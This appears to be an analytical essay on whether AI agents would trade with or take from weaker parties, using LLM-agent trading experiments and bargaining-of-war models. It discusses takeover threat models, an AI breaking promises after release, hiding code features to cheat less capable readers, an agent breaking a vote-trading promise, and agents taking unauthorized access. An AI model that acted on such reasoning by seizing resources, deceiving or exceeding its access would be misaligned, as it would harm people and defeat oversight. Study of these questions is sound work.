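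Across the 24 worlds, the agents made 180 transfers of energy but completed only 20 loans, so much of this activity looks more like help than exchange. In the 12 main worlds, 34 transfers went to agents that would otherwise have lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of those agents survived it. Removing the prompt's instruction to survive made little difference to this support.

The agents also traded votes for puzzles. Zhang and Shang counted eight cases in which a candidate promised an agent a puzzle in return for its vote and both sides delivered. In another case, a candidate promised a supporter one of the three puzzles but gave all three to other agents after winning the election. It later admitted to breaking its promise.

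In a separate world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but never transferred any energy. This is only one world, but the result fits the theory that agents must differ in some way to gain from trade, because energy was the only thing these agents could transfer.

Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. Agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. But they made 36 promises of puzzles and completed five swaps of votes for puzzles. There were still only three puzzles a day for six agents, so puzzles were still scarce. The only reward for puzzles was energy, which was now useless, so the agents were competing for work that brought them no material benefit. They may have done so because developers train language models to complete tasks.

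No single model shifted from trading energy to trading access, although the combined results look like such a shift. Nearly all the drop in transfers came from the two GPT worlds, where promises of puzzles didn't increase. The increase in promises came from the two DeepSeek worlds, which had few transfers to begin with. With two worlds for each model, the experiment shows that bargaining can continue after a vital resource becomes free, but not that it usually will. None of these experiments removed scarcity altogether.

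### Unusual goals

None of the trading experiments gave agents goals like those of the paperclip maker. The chip games came closest, since the value of a blue or red chip was an arbitrary number. GPT-4o still found trades that benefited its group, as bargaining theory would lead us to expect. But every player wanted as much value as possible and none wanted the others to fail, so the games don't test harder cases such as spite, absolute prohibitions and goals that a fixed amount of resources can satisfy.

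*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) used deliberately meaningless goals, including one about baking pineapple pizzas and throwing them away. But it tested how language-model agents bargain when one side makes threats, not whether they trade.

In Project Deal, an Anthropic employee named Mikaela told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The deal happened in the real market, so Anthropic now keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf. The agent chose the gift, but it shopped for itself only because Mikaela had told it to.

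## When would an agent take instead of trade?

An agent has reason to trade if a deal leaves it better off than no deal, but it might do better still by taking what it wants. Comparative advantage doesn't settle this, because the theory compares trading only with not trading and assumes that all the agents keep what they own. Whether a strong agent would take also depends on what it would lose in a fight and what it could do with the other agent's resources.

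### The limits of comparative advantage

Suppose a weak agent checks proofs for a strong one. The work is worth 2 chips an hour to the strong agent, which pays 1 chip an hour for it and gains 1. But the weak agent runs on its own energy supply, and the strong agent could use that energy to run another copy of itself and earn 5 chips an hour. Seizing the energy would leave the strong agent 4 chips an hour better off than trading. If it expects to use the energy for 100 hours, seizing it is more profitable than trading as long as the fight, the guards and any punishment cost less than 400 chips in total.

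The strong agent could also buy the energy. At a price of 3 chips an hour, it would gain 2 and the weak agent would earn three times its old wage. So a market can move the energy to the agent that produces the most with it, and seizure only saves the strong agent from paying for it. But a weak agent that sells all its energy stops running, so it may refuse to sell at any price.

People face less of this problem with each other because a worker who steals a colleague's food can't use it to make a second copy of himself. An AI with spare chips can do roughly that with stolen energy. It could also build a smaller program that checks proofs on less energy than the weak agent uses.

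Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had replaced many of them. There was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but that wage fell below the cost of its feed. Horses owned nothing they could live on instead. People own land, shares and savings, so if their wages fell similarly, their welfare would depend on whether they could keep that property.

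### The bargaining model of war

Seizure usually causes losses on both sides that they could avoid by making a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when they could agree beforehand on how to divide what they are fighting over.

Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 100. The strong one has a 90% chance of winning all of it in a fight, which would cost the strong agent 15 and the weak one 5. The strong agent can expect 90 − 15 = 75 from fighting, and the weak one 10 − 5 = 5. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the strong agent between 75 and 95. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, the strong agent wins with probability p, and the costs are c₁ for the strong agent and c₂ for the weak one, both prefer a deal when the strong agent's share is between

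p − c₁ and p + c₂.

The width of this range is the sum of the two agents' losses from fighting, so the more destructive the fight, the more deals are possible. Nash's bargaining solution is the midpoint, which gives the strong agent 85.

The result assumes that the prize can be divided, that neither side likes gambling, and that both know there is one true probability of winning. Like Nash's solution, it doesn't depend on what the agents want the prize for.

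Whether the strong agent demands anything depends on what it already has. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep the current division. If the strong agent already holds 80 of the 100, a fight would leave it worse off on average, so it has no reason to threaten one. If it holds only 50, it can demand another 25, and the weak agent is better off handing them over than fighting.

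If the strong agent is certain to win and would lose only 0.01 in the fight, it will accept nothing less than 99.99 of the 100 at stake. The weak agent may then give up nearly everything without a fight, which still counts as a successful bargain in the model. Fearon's argument therefore gives reason to expect rational agents to avoid wasteful fights, but not to respect each other's property.

### Why deals still fail

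Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose the weak agent finds a flaw in the strong one's security, raising the weak agent's chance of winning to 40%. It now expects 35 from a fight, but the strong agent doesn't know about the flaw and still expects 75, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. If the weak agent revealed the flaw, the strong one would repair it. If it claimed an advantage without saying what it was, the strong agent would have little reason to believe it, because an agent with no advantage would say the same.

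Fearon found this problem in the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Many Russians underrated the Japanese forces. Japan couldn't change their minds with an announcement, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Better information can sometimes lead to war. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in case they would satisfy him. As it learned more, it became convinced that satisfying him would be worse than fighting him. AIs that could read each other's goals might sometimes reach the same conclusion about each other.

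Prizes that can't be divided are a smaller obstacle, since rivals can draw lots for them. Fearon says Mafia bosses apparently did this to share out construction contracts. Powell argued that the real difficulty in such cases is commitment, because the loser of the draw might attack anyway.

#### The advantage of striking first

Suppose, in the dispute over 100, the strong agent wins 99% of the time if it attacks first but only 70% of the time if the weak agent does. The strong agent now needs at least 84 to refrain from attacking. The weak agent can expect 30 − 5 = 25 from attacking first, so it will leave the strong agent no more than 75. Both would still gain from a truce that held, but under any split of the 100, at least one of them would do better by attacking first.

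Repeated dealings don't deter an attack if the victim won't be around to retaliate. Fearon doubted that this problem alone had caused many wars, since European leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons for years before 1914. It could be more serious for software agents if one can disable another in seconds.

#### Promises from a growing power

According to Fearon, a more common problem in history is that one side is getting stronger. Suppose two AIs, A and B, share 100 units of compute a year, and each values next year's compute at 90% of this year's. Receiving all 100 units every year is then worth 1,000 units now. If they fought, each would lose the equivalent of 50 units, and the winner would keep all the compute for good. Today they are equally strong, but from next year A will have a 90% chance of winning.

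If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450. If it waits until next year, a fight will be worth only 0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = 50 to it. A can then demand 95 units a year, and B will have to accept the remaining 5. B therefore attacks now, because even if A gives it all 100 units this year to keep the peace, B's total from waiting is only 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145.

Splitting the compute equally forever would be worth 500 to each AI, more than either can expect from war. A would promise this today, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise. Neither AI has misunderstood the other. As Fearon explains, the declining side fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack.

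Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power also underlie the first-strike problem and disputes over things that make their owner stronger. Compute is one such thing, because an AI that gives up chips to avoid a fight will be weaker in the next dispute. AI systems may also gain or lose power much faster than states do.

Agents may also fight to avoid having to keep spending on defences. Suppose A and B stay equally strong, but each must spend 8 units a year to deter the other. This spending lowers the value of peace to each by a total of 80, to 420, while a war that ends the need for defences is worth 450. Powell described this as a separate reason to fight. A treaty to disarm would be better for both, but only if each could check that the other had complied.

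AIs may be able to bind themselves more firmly than states can, by running programs that a rival can read or by changing their goals in ways that a rival can verify. If these methods work, they would remove the most important obstacle in Fearon's analysis.

### The case that a superintelligence would take

Some AI safety researchers expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to leave others only what it has to. In the bargaining model, it would be almost certain to win a fight and would lose almost nothing by fighting. It could also design machines to do any task that people do for it, using less energy. If more resources would serve its goal, it would have a reason to take people's resources even if it didn't hate them.

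These researchers also doubt that people could make a deal with such an AI before it became powerful. Suppose somebody offers to release a paperclip-making AI from a locked computer in return for half the universe, and the AI agrees. Once free, it can keep its promise or use everything for paperclips. It has a reason to keep the promise only if the person would not have released an AI that was going to break it.

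The person therefore has to be able to tell an honest AI from a treacherous one. Suppose they can't, but they release this AI because they estimate a 50% chance that it is honest. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which might seem better than waiting for somebody else's AI. They would have released a treacherous AI on the same basis, so the AI loses nothing by being treacherous and doubles its paperclips.

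People can't yet read a model's goals from its weights, so they would struggle to tell an honest AI's proof of honesty from a dishonest AI's fake. The AI would also have to understand what people wanted done with their half. If people could check both its honesty and its understanding, they could probably build an AI that shared their goals, and they wouldn't need the deal. Competition makes people's position worse, because a rival company's AI might get released by promising less.

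This is a strong argument against relying on an AI's later gratitude, but a weaker one against deals in which the AI does its part first or others can still punish it for cheating. It also assumes a very large gap in power. An AI with a 10% chance of losing a fight and being shut down would have much more reason to bargain.

### The case for law and compromise

Other writers think that even AIs with alien goals would usually do better by trading than by fighting. Workers earn wages from billionaires, and some countries with almost no army live safely beside much stronger neighbours. A paperclip-making AI could likewise take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A takeover attempt might fail, and any accomplice the AI recruits could expose it.

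On this view, AIs will start within a system of property and contracts and will have reasons to preserve it. More capable models cost more to run, so there will probably be many AIs of different abilities rather than one that does everything. These AIs could enforce the law against each other, even if people no longer could. This resembles Hanson's view that selfish creatures can share an economy if somebody polices it.

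An AI might also decide not to take property because doing so might set a precedent for taking its own. Suppose it owns property worth 500 and newer models will eventually overtake it. It could join a group that plans to seize the property of everyone who has become obsolete, and its share would be 100. If the seizure raised its own chance of later losing everything by 30 percentage points, its expected loss would be 150, which is more than its share, so it should refuse to join.

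Critics reply that an AI acting alone would hardly affect the precedent, so it might as well steal. Defenders answer that ordinary law deals with lone thieves, while the concern about precedent restrains groups large enough to change the law. That seems right, but the restraint lasts only as long as the AIs expect to become weak. If technology stopped improving and the strongest AIs could see that nothing would overtake them, the 30 percentage points would fall to zero. Many AIs with the same goals might also act as one, making it easier for them to agree on whose property to take.

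The law offers little protection against persuasion either. If an AI were much better at arguing than its customers, it could talk them into bad purchases until they had nothing left, without breaking into anything.

Both sides appeal to the way people treat animals. People take honey from bees and land from wild animals without paying for either. Those who expect compromise answer that animals can't sign contracts or sue, whereas people could sign contracts with an AI and sue it. But inability to communicate isn't why horses lost their jobs. A shared language makes a deal possible, but the weaker party still needs something to offer or some protection for what it owns.

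Current AI agents have sometimes taken access that nobody gave them, so software may take when it could have asked. These cases do not show that taking would be the best choice for a stronger agent that others could detect and punish.

### A strong AI that still needs people

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, examines how a powerful AI would treat people if it gave their welfare no weight. In his models, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He starts with people in a fairly strong position and weakens it step by step.

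At first, people can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI then buys its zinc if punishing a theft would hurt people less than tolerating it. If a theft does people 30 units of harm and punishing it does them 10, the threat is believable, but if punishing it does them 50, the AI can steal safely.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. If it takes too much, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. Suppose the AI can take 100 units this year, after which it will get only 20 a year because people have left. Or it can take 60 every year, and they will stay. It does better to take the smaller amount if

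δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is what it gets from taking everything once, s is what it gets each year after that, T is the smaller yearly amount, and δ is how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Here 80δ must be at least 40, so the AI restrains itself if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson calls this competition between AIs a "market for theft".

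If people have nowhere to go, the same formula applies for a different reason. People who lose everything have no incentive to produce more zinc, so a patient AI takes only part of the zinc each year, as a ruler does with taxes. Thompson accepts that this could include slavery. The AI would feed and educate its slaves if that increased their output, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to steal. People can protect themselves by producing just enough zinc for their own use, which leaves little to take. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the extra zinc would be worth 50 to the AI after paying for it, while spending its time on something else would be worth 30. The AI will pay in advance if it values zinc delivered later at least 60% as much as zinc delivered now. Thompson adapted this model from research on trade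 with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

He concludes that an AI will take everything only if it is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. He expects a digital AI to be patient, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

The conclusion depends on people being worth keeping as producers. Thompson assumes that the AI gets less zinc after a total seizure than it would by taxing people, and he defends this with comparative advantage. But suppose that after seizing the mines, the AI runs them with its own machines and gets 80 units a year instead of 20. Taking 100 this year and 80 every year afterwards is better than taking 60 a year, however patient the AI is. A more patient AI has more reason to seize the mines, because it cares more about the extra zinc in later years.

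The model of payment in advance has a similar weakness. It assumes that the AI would rather ignore poor people than take the little they have. That is plausible if the AI wants only the zinc they might produce, but not if it wants the land they live on or the energy they use. Thompson's models are therefore most useful for a period when AIs are very strong but still depend on human work. They also give people a reason to keep some skills, or some control over supplies, that an AI can't quickly replace.

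### Buying from an agent that never buys back

A weak agent might lose everything even if nobody takes anything from it. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with a fixed amount of money, in which each agent spends a constant fraction of its money on each seller. If a person spends 10% of their money on an AI's services every month and no money comes back, they have about 48% left after seven months and almost nothing after a few years.

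The person loses money more slowly if the AI buys something in return, but still has to consider how much will come back. Suppose a person and an AI can each either spend all their money on the other's products or make everything themselves. In the model, an agent that makes things for itself pays itself, so it keeps the money. If the AI always buys from the person but the person never buys from the AI, the person ends up with all the money. If both buy from each other, each holds half on average. To make up for having half as many dollars, the person needs to get at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the AI's products as from their own. Cai and colleagues proved that two agents will trade in equilibrium only if both can at least double their benefit per dollar by trading.

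They then considered two AIs and two people, where each AI offers every buyer more per dollar than either person does. The AIs gain nothing by buying from people, so people who buy from the AIs run out of money. In equilibrium, the AIs trade only with each other or themselves, and so do the people. People would therefore get no benefit from superintelligence however good its products were, which explains the claim in the title that it may be useless.

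The result assumes that prices never change. In an ordinary market, people who were running out of money would charge less. If checking a proof costs an AI 50 cents and a person charges $1, the person can cut the price to 40 cents, giving the AI a reason to buy. Comparative advantage works through such price changes. They could keep people from running out of money, though a person might not be able to live on 40 cents a proof.

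It is also unclear why an AI that buys nothing from people would want their money. In the model, an agent benefits from every dollar it spends on its own products, so money works more like a productive resource than a currency. The argument makes more sense with energy or land in place of dollars. People who sold their land to pay for AI services, and earned nothing from the AI's owners, would run out of land. Lowering the price of human work would help only if buyers still wanted that work.

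Real buyers would also notice that they were getting poorer and change what they bought. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) removed the assumption of fixed spending, so that agents can adjust their spending to their wealth. In a small example, two people and an AI share one unit of wealth. One person gets a benefit of 100 from spending it on the AI's services but only 5 from spending it on the other person's services.

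If the wealth never comes back from the AI, the first person gets 100 once. If the two people keep buying from each other, the first person gets 5 every second round, which is worth more than 100 in total if that person values each round at more than about 97.5% as much as the one before. At 99%, it is worth about 250. Yang and colleagues use the example to argue that people can do best by not buying from the AI, even though it offers twenty times the immediate benefit. But people usually have other options, such as spending a little on the AI, taxing its sales, or owning shares in the company that runs it, and any of these could bring some of the wealth back.

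### AI systems of similar power

Most of these arguments favour trade more strongly when the agents are about equally powerful. In the first example, the strong agent gained by seizing energy because it could use that energy to earn 5 chips an hour and the weak agent couldn't. Two similar AIs would earn about the same from a unit of energy, so neither would gain much by taking it from the other, and both would lose by fighting over it. They could still gain from trade if they had different skills or resources.

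The bargaining range between equals is also fairer, as it was between the paperclip maker and the staple maker, but the outcome of a fight is harder to predict. In one of Fearon's examples, two sides dispute $100, and a fight would cost each of them $20. If both were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting, so no split of the $100 would satisfy both. An AI that expected its rival to improve quickly would also have a reason to attack early.

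Similar AIs may find it easier to establish trust with each other than with people. A superintelligence might understand another's code well enough to tell whether it would keep a promise. The researchers who expect AIs to take from people point out that this needn't protect anyone who can't read the code as well. An AI could hide a feature in its code that only a very capable reader would find, then keep its promises to agents that found it and cheat the rest.

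In Cai and colleagues' model, money can keep circulating among AIs that offer each other enough, because each has a reason to buy from the others. In Thompson's model, an AI can steal from people but not from an equally strong rival. People can also turn from one rival to another, but only while the rivals compete. If a weaker agent owns 20 chips and two strong AIs each stop the other from taking them, the strong AIs could agree to take 10 each. Both would gain and neither would become stronger than the other, so the weaker agent would need protection beyond their rivalry.
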